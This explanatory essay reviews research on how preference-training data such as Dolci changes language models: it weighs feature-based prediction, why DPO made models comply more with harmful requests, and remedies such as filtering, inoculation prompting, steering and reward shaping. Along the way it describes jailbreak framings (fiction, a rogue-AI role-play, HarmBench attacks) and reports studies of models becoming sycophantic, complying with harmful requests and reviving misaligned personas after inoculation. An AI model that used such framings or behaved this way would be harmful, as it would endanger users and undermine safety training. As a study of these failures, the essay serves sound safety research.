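R² can be high even when the predicted changes are the wrong size. If the method predicted changes of 10, 20 and 30 for three clusters and the actual changes were 1, 2 and 3, R² would be a perfect 1. If a few clusters change far more than the rest, predicting those few well can also produce a high R², even when the other predictions are poor. Bhalla and colleagues describe their test as comparing the predicted and actual order of the clusters, but they don't report the number of clusters or a rank correlation, which would be less sensitive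 to extreme values.

The prompts came from the data the model had just trained on, where the effects of training should be easiest to find. The responses were new, so the model wasn't just repeating what it had seen, but users will send other prompts. Goodfire tested some of its predictions on other prompts, and all of those it reports were correct. The model refused fewer harmful requests, and four narrower behaviors became more common. But the researchers selected these behaviors because they were striking, and they don't report how many other predictions they tried. A more informative test would pick 50 predictions at random from the ranked list, use new prompts for each, and count how many came true.

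The R² figures also concern clusters of features, not behaviors that a user would notice. An increase in a cluster about scripture and worship could mean that the model brings up religion more often, quotes more from texts it was already discussing, or uses a few words common in religious writing. To predict from an expected increase in a cluster that the model will comply with dangerous requests written as stories, someone has to rely on a language model's label and their own reading of the pairs, and the R² of 0.9 doesn't measure how reliable that step is.

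The researchers used features from an autoencoder both to make the predictions and to check them. This makes the predictions easy to compare with the results, but if no feature corresponds to some behavior, the method won't predict a change in it and the test won't count the change as a miss. Separate measurements, such as the safety benchmarks, don't have this weakness, but they cover only behaviors somebody has thought to test.

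The planted habits could provide a stronger test. Goodfire writes that it used its pipeline to identify the "goblin" habit and that this validated the method, but the experiment in the paper supports only part of this claim. Bhalla and colleagues found the direction for goblins from a separate set of examples generated for that purpose, so they already knew what they were looking for. They then tested whether several fixes could remove the habit. They don't report a trial in which someone who didn't know about the goblins ran either pipeline on the altered dataset and found goblins near the top of the list.

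### Would a simpler method do as well?

Some success is unsurprising, because a model that has learned to favor the chosen responses should write more like them, however the resemblance is measured. Counting how often each word appears in chosen and rejected responses might also predict quite well which words the model will use more after training. Bhalla and colleagues compare their two pipelines only with each other, so their results don't show how much the autoencoder adds over a method like this.

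Goodfire argues for its method over alternatives but doesn't report a comparison with them. It points out that a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the overall meaning of a passage, combines every aspect of the text, while separate features make it possible to tell a response's subject from its tone. A language model that reads the dataset and predicts the result "has to guess what will be learned", Goodfire writes, "whereas we can measure it directly".

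This overstates the difference between Goodfire's method and asking a language model for a prediction. Goodfire directly measures how often certain features appear in chosen and rejected responses. It then infers that the model will change accordingly, and the R² test is the evidence for that inference. A language model's prediction would also be an inference, and researchers could test it the same way. Goodfire also relies on a language model to interpret its clusters.

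Other researchers already use language models for this purpose. One prompt in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a language model an entire dataset and asks it to predict how training on that data would change another model's behavior, even on prompts unrelated to the data. Each prediction has to be specific enough to test and refer to something concrete in the dataset. Dolci is far too large for a single prompt, so a language model would have to read samples or one topic group at a time, and it might miss a slight tendency. Goodfire's statistics cover the whole dataset and are well suited to finding such tendencies. Unlike a count of features, though, a language model can reason about how a model might apply what it learned to situations the dataset doesn't contain. The two methods might work best together.

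Other studies provide some evidence that activations contain information that simpler methods miss. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a longer account of the project in which Sun and colleagues predicted changes in Olmo's values, compares activations with text embeddings. Activations predicted changes better for DPO, but embeddings did better for supervised fine-tuning. Training on faulty code weakened some of the model's safety-related values. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, but embeddings did not usefully predict them because the prompts looked like ordinary programming requests. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), methods based on keywords and on meaning predicted no effect from data that gave a model a hidden bias toward pandas. A method based on the model's internal representations predicted a rate of 23.2%, while the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Neither study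 used Goodfire's pipelines, so the size of the pipelines' advantage over simpler methods on Dolci is still unknown.

The most obvious alternative is to train the model and examine the result. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this may take no more compute than predicting the changes. Assuming the responses in Dolci average 500 tokens, the pairs contain about 260 million response tokens, roughly a third as much text as Goodfire used to train its autoencoder. A developer could then use the same features to compare responses from before and after training, as Bhalla and colleagues did in their test, which would also reveal changes that nobody had thought to look for. Prediction is more useful when the model is large or when a developer wants to compare many datasets, because one autoencoder can be used for all of them. It also identifies the pairs that favor a behavior, which comparing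 responses does not.

### When the difference between responses misleads

The work on Olmo's values also gives two reasons to be careful with such predictions. The first is that many predictions can succeed for the same reason. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the change in Olmo's values came from the model refusing less often, and that their method was probably just detecting this. If a model refuses less often, every value that depends on refusing also falls, so a method that detects only the drop in refusals appears to make dozens of correct predictions.

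The same could be true of Goodfire's feature clusters. Clusters for apologies, warnings and safety advice may fall together, while clusters for headings, lists and bold text rise together. An R² of 0.9 might then reflect a few correct predictions about broad changes in style and caution, rather than hundreds of separate ones. Researchers could check this by removing the largest shared patterns from both the predicted and actual changes and recalculating R² on the remainder.

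The difference between two responses also doesn't show how either compares with what the model would already write. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* describes training Olmo on a preference dataset meant to make models harmless. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer. It became less safe, apparently because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. Both of Goodfire's pipelines rely on the difference between chosen and rejected responses and leave out the model's own, so their predictions could be wrong in the same way for a similar dataset.

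The researchers on that project also trained Olmo on a smaller version of its own preference data, and then on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Training on the swapped labels clearly pushed Olmo toward refusing, as expected, while the original labels produced smaller changes that were harder to predict. A method based only on differences between the responses would have predicted equal and opposite changes. The researchers concluded that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo the caution it had already learned.

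## Why did preference training make the models refuse fewer harmful requests?

All four models in Goodfire's safety study gave harmful responses more often after preference training. Bhalla and colleagues ran the same tests on each SFT checkpoint and on the DPO model trained from it. Each cell below gives the SFT figure, then the DPO figure.

| Model | Harmful responses | Safety score (out of 100) | Benign compliance |
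|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 84.9 → 75.8 | 88.8% → 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 87.4 → 83.0 | 89.6% → 98.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.4 → 81.5 | 90.0% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tulu 3) | 7.4% → 19.7% | 91.1 → 77.5 | 88.4% → 97.6% |

The largest model changed the most, and it was trained on Tulu 3's preference pairs, so the problem is not limited to Dolci. All four models also gained between 3 and 12 points in accuracy, so a developer who looked only at capability scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

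Olmo 3 7B changed least. Its rate of harmful responses rose by 1.2 points, which could be chance, since the paper gives one figure per model and no margin of error. Its safety score fell by 4.4 points, a clearer change but still the smallest drop among the four models. The evidence that preference training made Olmo less safe therefore comes mainly from the 32B version.

The safety score combines results from the tests' own scoring rules. The researchers calculated the rate of harmful responses separately, from the raw text, so the two measures can differ. For example, a model might accept a dangerous request but write something too vague to be useful.

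### The safety tests

The tests differ mainly in how they disguise harmful requests, and two of them also check that the model still answers harmless ones.

| Test | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct version | Plainly worded harmful requests | Refuse |
| HarmBench, five attack versions | Harmful requests altered to get past safeguards | Refuse |
| StrongREJECT | Requests for help that developers generally forbid | Refuse |
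| DoAnythingNow | Harmful requests that tell the model to play a character without rules | Refuse |
| WildJailbreak, harmful part | Harmful requests disguised with tactics from real chats | Refuse |
| WildJailbreak, benign part | Harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | Answer |
| XSTest | Harmless questions that sound dangerous, along with truly harmful ones | Answer the harmless ones and refuse the rest |

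One of the five HarmBench attacks uses human-written jailbreaks, another rewords the request using persuasion techniques, and a third has a language model write the attack. The fourth adds a string of near-gibberish found by automated search to work, and the fifth has a language model refine its attack over many attempts. The last two were developed against other models, so they test whether an attack carries over to a new one.

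### Fewer refusals of every kind

The models also became more willing to answer harmless requests. Every compliance rate the study reports for these requests is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 prompts. If so, Olmo 3 7B refused 26 of them before preference training and 5 afterward. Bhalla and colleagues also found that the SFT checkpoints refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest than the DPO models did.

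So part of the change is a general shift toward answering requests. This is partly an improvement, since few people want an assistant that refuses a tenth of the harmless requests it misreads. A developer could reasonably accept a few more harmful responses in exchange for fewer of these refusals, depending on how harmful the responses are.

Benign compliance rose by a similar amount in every model, between 8 and 10 points, but harmful responses rose by about 1 point in Olmo 3 7B and by 12 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If a general willingness to answer were the only cause, harmful responses would probably have risen more evenly across the models. The comparison is rough, because benign compliance had almost reached its maximum in every model and could not have risen much further. Still, it gives a reason to look for preference pairs that specifically reward compliance with harmful requests.

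### The pairs that reward compliance

Dolci contains many such pairs. In the typical case Goodfire describes, the user frames a harmful request as fiction or a hypothetical. One prompt sets up an imaginary world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a seller of an unnamed substance. The chosen response accepts the premise and goes along with the request, while the rejected response refuses.

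The trained model behaves the same way. Goodfire gave both checkpoints a question about an illegal weapon modification, framed as research for a thriller. The SFT checkpoint refused and suggested something else. The DPO model treated the story as a reason to help and tried to answer. In a similar example in the paper, it surrounded its answer with disclaimers.

Such pairs can affect requests that have nothing to do with fiction, perhaps because refusals tend to share a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while stories differ from one another. Under the DPO loss, each pair that rejects a refusal makes these phrases less likely, and the effects add up. Ai2's recipe probably makes this worse because it divides each response's log-probability by its length. If the rejected refusal has 12 tokens and the chosen story has 400, each refusal token gets about 33 times as much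 weight as each story token. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has measured how much it matters.

Ai2 probably didn't intend these labels, since neither of its main ways of making pairs asks specifically whether the model should have answered.

### How Goodfire found single pairs

To find these pairs among 260,000, Bhalla and colleagues used the refusal direction, which they had derived from the SFT checkpoint's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They calculated it separately for each model, from a layer near the middle of the smaller models and about a third of the way through the larger ones. A response's refusal score is the highest score of any of its tokens along this direction. The researchers then rank the pairs by

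gap = (refusal score of the rejected response) − (refusal score of the chosen response)

A large gap means that the rejected response refuses and the chosen one does not. The following scores are invented:

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected refuses | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Chosen complies after a stern warning, rejected refuses | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Both comply | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
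| Both refuse | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | 4.1 | 0.7 | −3.4 |

Using the highest score rather than the average makes sense because a response can refuse in one sentence and then spend several paragraphs on safer alternatives, which would dilute the refusal in an average. But as the second row shows, a chosen response that gives dangerous instructions after saying "I can't recommend this" may score almost as high as a refusal, in which case the pair will rank too low. The DPO models themselves tend to comply under disclaimers, which suggests that the dataset contains responses like this.

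The gap also doesn't depend on whether the request was harmful. A pair whose rejected response refuses to explain how to kill a computer process would rank as high as one whose rejected response refuses to help with a weapon. The pair for the pond fan fiction has the same structure, with a story as the chosen response and a one-sentence refusal as the rejected one. Removing the top of this list will therefore discard some pairs that trained the model to stop refusing needlessly.

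### Two meanings of "traced"

Goodfire and Ai2 both say that Goodfire traced the loss of safety to individual examples. This could mean that certain pairs score high on a measure of what they reward, or that training the model without them changes its behavior. The ranking provides the first kind of evidence for every pair in the dataset, and anyone can read the top-ranked pairs and see that they favor complying over refusing.

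A high score doesn't show that a pair had any effect. The model may have learned little from it, or might have learned the same thing from other pairs. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests several scoring methods on Olmo's SFT data, and its title is a reason for caution. It removes the highest-scoring examples, trains again, and compares the result with removing random examples, which is the right way to settle the question.

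Bhalla and colleagues ran most of this test by removing the 5% of pairs with the largest gaps, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci, and repeating the preference training. In all four models, the rate of harmful responses fell to the SFT level or below, for instance from 13.2% to 5.8% in Olmo 3 7B. This is good evidence that the pairs matter as a group. A comparison run that removed a random 5% of the pairs would make it stronger. The researchers don't report one, but it would be surprising if random removal had an effect this large in every model.

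No experiment of this kind tests a single pair. Removing one of 260,000 would change the model too little for anyone to detect. Goodfire writes that its method reveals "which particular examples cause the erosion of safeguards", but the retraining supports this claim only for thousands of examples together. Ai2 more cautiously describes individual examples as "associated with" the increase in compliance.

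Ai2 writes that Goodfire traced "part of" the regression but doesn't explain why only part. After retraining, three of the four models gave fewer harmful responses than before preference training. This doesn't show that the removed pairs were the whole cause, because some parts of the dataset make harmful responses more likely and others make them less likely.

Suppose the pairs with large gaps push a model 10 units toward harmful compliance, pairs that reward answering harmless requests push it another 4, and pairs that reward refusing harmful ones push it back 8. The model moves 6 units toward compliance. Without the first group, it would instead move 4 units toward refusal, so the whole increase in compliance would disappear. Removing only the second group would also cut the increase by two thirds, from 6 units to 2. When causes offset each other like this, there is no single correct way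 to divide the change among them. "Part of" fits this evidence well, whether or not Ai2 chose the phrase for this reason.

### An earlier test on Olmo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study from earlier in 2026 by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, did include random removal. It examined OLMo 2 7B, from the previous generation of Ai2's models. Aranguri also co-wrote the later paper, so the two studies are not independent, but they use different preference data and rank it differently.

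The researchers had noticed that preference training made this model comply with certain harmful requests if the user added an instruction about form, such as a word limit. In one example, the user asks for a message that spreads false information about a competitor. The DPO model never complied in 100 attempts, but it complied in 95 of 100 when the request included a 50-word limit. The SFT checkpoint refused every time, with or without the limit. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

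Xiao and Aranguri first built a probe, here a direction that represents the change in behavior. They had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests, and they added between one and three instructions about form to each. They then looked for requests that only the DPO model answered harmfully, and only when the extra instructions were present. They found 150. For each one, they ran both models' responses through the SFT checkpoint and calculated

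b = (average activations on the DPO response) − (average activations on the SFT response)

The probe is the average of these 150 vectors. Adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations made that model comply too, but again only when the request came with an instruction about form. This suggests the probe captures the specific behavior and not just a general willingness to comply.

For every preference pair they calculated a matching vector,

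p = (average activations on the chosen response) − (average activations on the rejected response)

and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of p and the probe. This number is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With a probe of (3, 4), a pair with p = (6, 8) would score 1 and a pair with p = (4, −3) would score 0. Real scores ran from about 0.59 down to −0.63.

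In each of the five top pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Four of the requests were for comic or sexual material about real or fictional people, and the fifth was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. One of the stories, about a television character bathing, closely resembles the pond fan fiction in Dolci. None of the five requests was for dangerous instructions, so pairs about merely tasteless requests can apparently weaken refusals of serious ones too.

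The five lowest pairs had the opposite labels, and some of them rewarded excessive caution. In one, the chosen response was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television program. The researchers also sorted a random sample of pairs into clusters and found one that rewarded complying with harmful requests and another that rewarded refusing them. This dataset, too, rewarded both behaviors, but its net effect was to make the models comply more often.

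Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data, retrained from the SFT checkpoint and tested the results on 120 harmful requests from real chats, each with an instruction about form:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

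Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe worked better than removing the same number at random. It also beat two other rankings, one from a language model that judged how toxic each response was and one from a method that estimates each pair's influence on the model's parameters. With only 3,000 pairs removed, both of those rankings did better than the probe.

The 84% is not directly comparable with the other results. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove more than a third of the dataset, while dropping the 30,000 pairs removes 8%. The 84% is also the best result from four ways of choosing which models to drop, each of which selected a different set. It came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

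The changes did little damage to the model's other abilities. Filtering had no noticeable effect on grade-school mathematics or on following instructions, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. According to the main text, filtering did not make the model refuse harmless requests more often, but according to the appendix, both filtering and swapping slightly increased these refusals.

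Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $30, compared with $320 for the influence method and $500 for the language model judge. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers had to generate and score 3.2 million responses, 100 from each of two models to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without the extra instructions. A developer who already had 150 good examples of the behavior could skip most of this work.

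The probe also requires a preference-trained model, because it is built from the difference between that model's responses and the earlier checkpoint's. It can therefore explain a change only after it has happened. The refusal direction in the later study needs only the SFT checkpoint, so a developer who already suspects that training might reduce refusals can use it to rank the pairs before training on them.

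## How can training be changed so that a model does not learn an unwanted behavior?

The simplest remedy is to delete the preference pairs that teach the unwanted behavior, but those pairs usually teach other things too. Deleting the photon pair to reduce flattery, for example, would also remove the physics it teaches. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compare deletion with three other remedies, which change the prompt, the model's activations or the training loss. Other researchers had already proposed versions of all four, but the paper adds an argument that they work by the same principle and tests them on a dataset that a developer had actually used.

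### Subtracting one concept from the reward

The argument starts from the formula behind DPO, in which β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Under a reward r, the best possible model gives response y to prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is called an exponential tilt, because it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If β is 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by about 2.7.

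Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of terms, r = r₁ + r₂ + …, one for each concept. Each term is the logarithm of the score that a classifier for that concept would give the response. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the formula becomes

π* = π₀ · exp(r₁ / β) · exp(r₂ / β) · … / Z

If r₂ is the term for flattery, subtracting it from the reward removes one factor from the product and leaves the others in place. The researchers call this "explaining away", a phrase from probability theory. Someone who sees a wet lawn may suspect rain, but has less reason to suspect it after learning that the sprinkler was on. In the same way, if something other than the model's general habits accounts for the flattery in the chosen responses, training should change those habits less.

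For this to work cleanly, the concepts have to be statistically independent. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and half are flattering, that each quality earns a reward of 1, and that β is 1. In one version of the model, the two qualities are independent. In the other they are linked, so that 80% of the correct answers are also flattering and 80% of the flattering ones are also correct. The formula gives these results:

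| What earns a reward | Independent: correct | Independent: flattering | Linked: correct | Linked: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correctness and flattery | 73% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 50% | 73% | 64% |

When correctness and flattery are independent, subtracting the reward for flattery returns flattery to its starting level without lowering correctness. When they are linked, the same subtraction lowers correctness by 10 points and still leaves flattery well above 50%, because rewarding correct answers also makes flattering ones more common.

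The formula also describes the best possible model under a given reward, while the paper's DPO runs make a single pass through the data with a small learning rate. The formula is therefore a better guide to which way a remedy pushes the model than to how far.

The four remedies differ in what the developer changes:

| Method | What changes during training | Applied to a habit of mentioning goblins |
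|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The examples | Delete pairs, or single words, that mention goblins |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt | Ask for goblins in the prompt |
| Activation steering | The model's activations | Add the goblin direction to them |
| Reward shaping | The loss | Give the model less credit for preferring responses with goblins |

### Filtering examples or words

Developers have long filtered whole documents out of training data, for example to reduce toxic language. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained small models from scratch and tried to keep the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. A classifier flagged medical tokens in the training text, and the researchers then applied either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model could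 read a flagged token as context but was not trained to predict it. With removal, the researchers also replaced the token with a placeholder, so the model could not read it.

Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but did less damage to biology knowledge. The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model. It needed about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model.

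Before preference training, the model can usually already produce the unwanted behavior, and the aim is to avoid making it more common. Developers can filter whole examples by deleting pairs, as in the experiment that removed the 5% of pairs with the largest refusal gaps. They can also filter tokens, which deletes only the offending words. In the photon pair, a developer could delete "profoundly valid" and keep the explanation. Token filtering only works when the behavior is in particular words, which is true of bold text but not of a condescending tone.

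Filtering can't make a model learn a behavior that isn't in the data. But if the remaining pairs favor the opposite of the unwanted behavior, training on them can move the model past its starting point, as it did for refusals in three of the four models.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting leaves the training responses unchanged and adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, and a separate team led by Nevan Wichers described the technique in October 2025.

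In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat prompts in Spanish and in capitals too. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

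The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already expects Spanish words, so training on them changes it little, but nothing in the prompt leads it to expect the capitals. Two further results support this explanation. An instruction about insecure code prevented a model trained on such code from becoming malicious in general, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws did not. An instruction that relied on an invented fact, such as a character named Bob who speaks Spanish, worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

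In DPO, the effect appears in the margin Δ, which measures how much the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In their formatting experiment, Bhalla and colleagues gave the instruction only to the model in training, while the reference model received the original prompt. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that asking for goblins raises the log-probability of a chosen response full of goblins from −80 to −62. If the instruction applies only to the chosen response, Δ is 18 before the model has learned anything. The weight on the pair's gradient, σ(−βΔ), therefore starts at 0.14 instead of the usual 0.5. If the reference model had also received the instruction, Δ would have started at zero.

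The instruction has to bring out the unwanted behavior to work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that instructions work better the more strongly they elicit the unwanted trait. In the paper's own experiments with harmful advice, the instructions often failed to elicit any, perhaps because the model refused to follow them. This could be a serious obstacle for safety training, where the starting model tends to refuse to produce the unwanted behavior. Goodfire dropped the method from its refusal experiments after finding no consistent benefit.

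The behavior can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on data that would otherwise have led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Models trained with one inoculation instruction never did so under ordinary conditions, but they did so 90% of the time when the researchers repeated the instruction, and often when the researchers paraphrased it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a related technique, prompts that mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raised the rate of misaligned behavior from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to revive the behavior if it puts the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, even if the wording is different.

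How much this matters depends on the behavior. Few developers would mind if a model mentioned goblins when a user asked for them. It would be more serious if an inoculated model gave weapon instructions when a prompt happened to resemble its training prompts, and tests with ordinary prompts would not reveal the problem.

### Adding the unwanted direction

Early work on steering, which *VSPO* (2026) summarizes, aimed to change a model's output without further training. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which steers a model during training to keep it from acquiring a trait. Counterintuitively, the developer adds the direction for the trait they want to avoid. The same year, Helena Casademunt and colleagues published a related method that instead removes a concept's direction from the activations during training.

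To steer the model during training, the developer replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. With the goblin direction and an α of 3, a token whose component along v was 0.5 now has a component of 3.5. The steered model already assigns a high probability to responses about goblins, so Δ starts above zero, as it does with an inoculation prompt, and training has less to add. After training, the developer stops adding the direction. Steering away from a trait during training should have the opposite effect, because the model has to learn the trait more strongly to compensate for the steering.

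Bhalla and colleagues base the comparison between prompting and steering on work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who found that the effects of the two on a model's log-odds add together. In an invented example, a model's log-odds that a concept is relevant start at −4, which is a probability of about 2%. An instruction that adds 3 would raise the probability to 27%, and steering that adds 2 would raise it to 12%. Together they would raise the log-odds to 1, or 73%. The rule holds only within the range where steering has a predictable effect, and very strong steering can make a model incoherent.

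Steering can change more than the intended trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (invented facts). Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The strongest preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 28% to 76%, depending on the model, but hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three.

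Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 22%, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it fell from 72% to 4%. This was an improvement, and it may partly have undone damage from the hallucination examples, which seem to have weakened refusals. But the steering was not meant to change refusals, and the change did not show up in the models' scores for general knowledge and coherence. With sycophancy, the changes in safety were smaller and their direction varied between tests. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

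### Changing the loss

Reward shaping is the most direct of the four methods. The developer scores each response for the concept and subtracts a multiple of the score from the reward. Ryan Park and colleagues did something similar in 2024 to stop DPO from making models wordy, using response length as the score. Bhalla and colleagues use scores from the model's activations, so the method can be applied to concepts that are harder to measure than length.

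In the refusal experiments, the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, measured in standard deviations, and λ is a weight that the developer picks. The new term stays fixed throughout training, because the scores come from a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The pair's pull on the model becomes σ(−βΔ − λ(s⁺ − s⁻)). At the start of training, when Δ is zero, a weight of −2 gives these values:

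| Pair | s⁺ − s⁻ | Added term | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected refuses | −2 | +4 | 0.02 |
| Both refuse, or both comply | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | +2 | −4 | 0.98 |

The model now learns almost nothing from the first kind of pair and nearly twice as much as usual from the third, so reward shaping can strengthen a behavior as well as block one. The developer can make the effect milder or stronger by changing the weight. For example, a weight of −0.5 would make the first pull 0.27 and the third 0.73.

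The third pair's pull starts at no more than twice that of an ordinary pair, but it lasts longer. When βΔ reaches 4, an ordinary pair's pull has fallen to 0.02, while the third pair's is still 0.5. The model has to separate the third pair's two responses much further before the pair stops affecting it.

Since the added term is fixed, it changes how much the model learns from a pair but not what it learns. If a chosen response complies with a harmful request and is also well written, a pull of 0.02 suppresses learning of both the compliance and the good writing. Reward shaping therefore resembles example filtering, except that it can reduce a pair's influence without removing the pair. It can separate two concepts only if other pairs in the dataset contain one without the other. Inoculation and steering may be more selective within a single response, because they change which words the model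 already expects, and the model learns less from words it expects.

Developers who reuse the method should check the sign of the weight. In the formula above, a negative weight strengthens refusals. Bhalla and colleagues describe the added term in the same way, but they used positive weights to make a model more playful. One of the two descriptions presumably has the sign reversed.

In the playfulness experiment, increasing the weight made Llama 3.1 8B more playful but less accurate. Its average accuracy fell by 0.3 points at a weight of 1, 3.3 points at 8 and 10.7 points at 32. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 25.5% to almost zero at the highest weight.

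Accuracy fell much less when the researchers limited the change to relevant pairs. They rewarded a poetic style only in pairs whose chosen response was creative writing, which were about 6,400 pairs, or 2.4% of Dolci. Even at a weight of 64, average accuracy stayed within a point of the usual DPO model's. The model made a modest gain of 40 Elo points on a creative-writing benchmark. Under the standard Elo formula, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

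### Removing planted habits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using five habits they had planted in the data: mentioning goblins, relentless cheerfulness, avoiding any position on contested questions, bureaucratic formality, and overconfidence. Goodfire chose goblins to refer to a similar failure in real models.

In each planted pair, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a chosen response that displayed the habit and a rejected one that answered the same prompt neutrally. Planting the habit in about 5% of the preference pairs and SFT responses was enough to change the model's general behavior. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to prompts from OLMES, which are mainly math, logic and science questions. When a user asked it to explain the lung disease sarcoidosis for a five-year-old, it described sneaky goblins making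 clumps in the lungs. After training with reward shaping, it described clumps of cells instead.

An OpenAI model judged how often each habit appeared, both on OLMES and on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The judge had to quote the words that displayed the habit before it could count a response. The methods performed as follows:

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Delete words that score above a threshold | Worked for goblins, less reliable for the other four habits |
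| Inoculation prompting | Add the instruction to the chosen side only | Reduced all five habits fairly consistently |
| Activation steering | Strength of 3 | Reduced all five habits fairly consistently |
| Reward shaping | Weight of 4, or 2 for cheerfulness | Reduced all five habits fairly consistently |

Token filtering is probably weak because it removes only particular words. Deleting "goblin" removes most of that habit, but formality also depends on sentence structure. The researchers left out example filtering because it would have been too easy, since a perfect filter would delete all the planted pairs and leave ordinary preference training.

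This test favored the methods. The researchers knew which habits they had planted, and they found the direction for each one using separate examples that GPT-4.1-mini had written with and without the habit. On new examples of the same kind, the directions identified the habits almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 1. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that contain the habit with the share of examples containing the habit that are flagged, and 1 is a perfect score.) The experiment shows that the methods can remove a known habit when a good detector is available. A developer who discovers a strange habit in a real dataset would have to build the detector first.

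The two responses in each planted pair also differed mainly in the habit, so removing the habit's influence did the model little other harm. The responses in real preference pairs rarely differ mainly in one behavior.

A direction can be good at detecting a habit but poor at producing it. The direction for avoiding positions had an F1 score of 0.97, but steering with it scored 0.20 out of 2 on a test of whether the output was fluent and relevant and displayed the habit. The direction for overconfidence had the same F1 score but scored 1.58 on the steering test. Reward shaping and filtering use a direction only to detect a habit, while steering uses it to change the model's behavior, so the best direction for one method may not suit another.

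### Removing one kind of formatting at a time

The second test used habits that the model learned from Dolci without anyone planting them. Preference training made Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one habit at a time and then measured all five. Formatting is easy to measure because a simple text search can count it without a judge model.

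They combined the methods with several tools for recognizing a style, including the difference between average activations, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, and two kinds of probe. Probes are small classifiers trained on activations. A linear probe scores each token separately, while an attention probe also takes earlier tokens into account. To filter examples and apply inoculation, they found the relevant responses with a text search.

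The researchers report the results as recovery:

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate after the modified DPO) / (rate after DPO − rate after SFT)

Suppose bold text appears in 20% of responses before preference training and in 60% afterward. A method that brings the rate down to 30% has a recovery of 75%, and one that brings it down to 10% has a recovery of 125%, which means it overshot the original rate.

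Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall. With the right tool, they brought formatting close to its level before preference training and mostly kept the accuracy gains. Token filtering worked much better on formatting than on most of the planted habits, as one would expect, because a table or an emoji occupies particular tokens.

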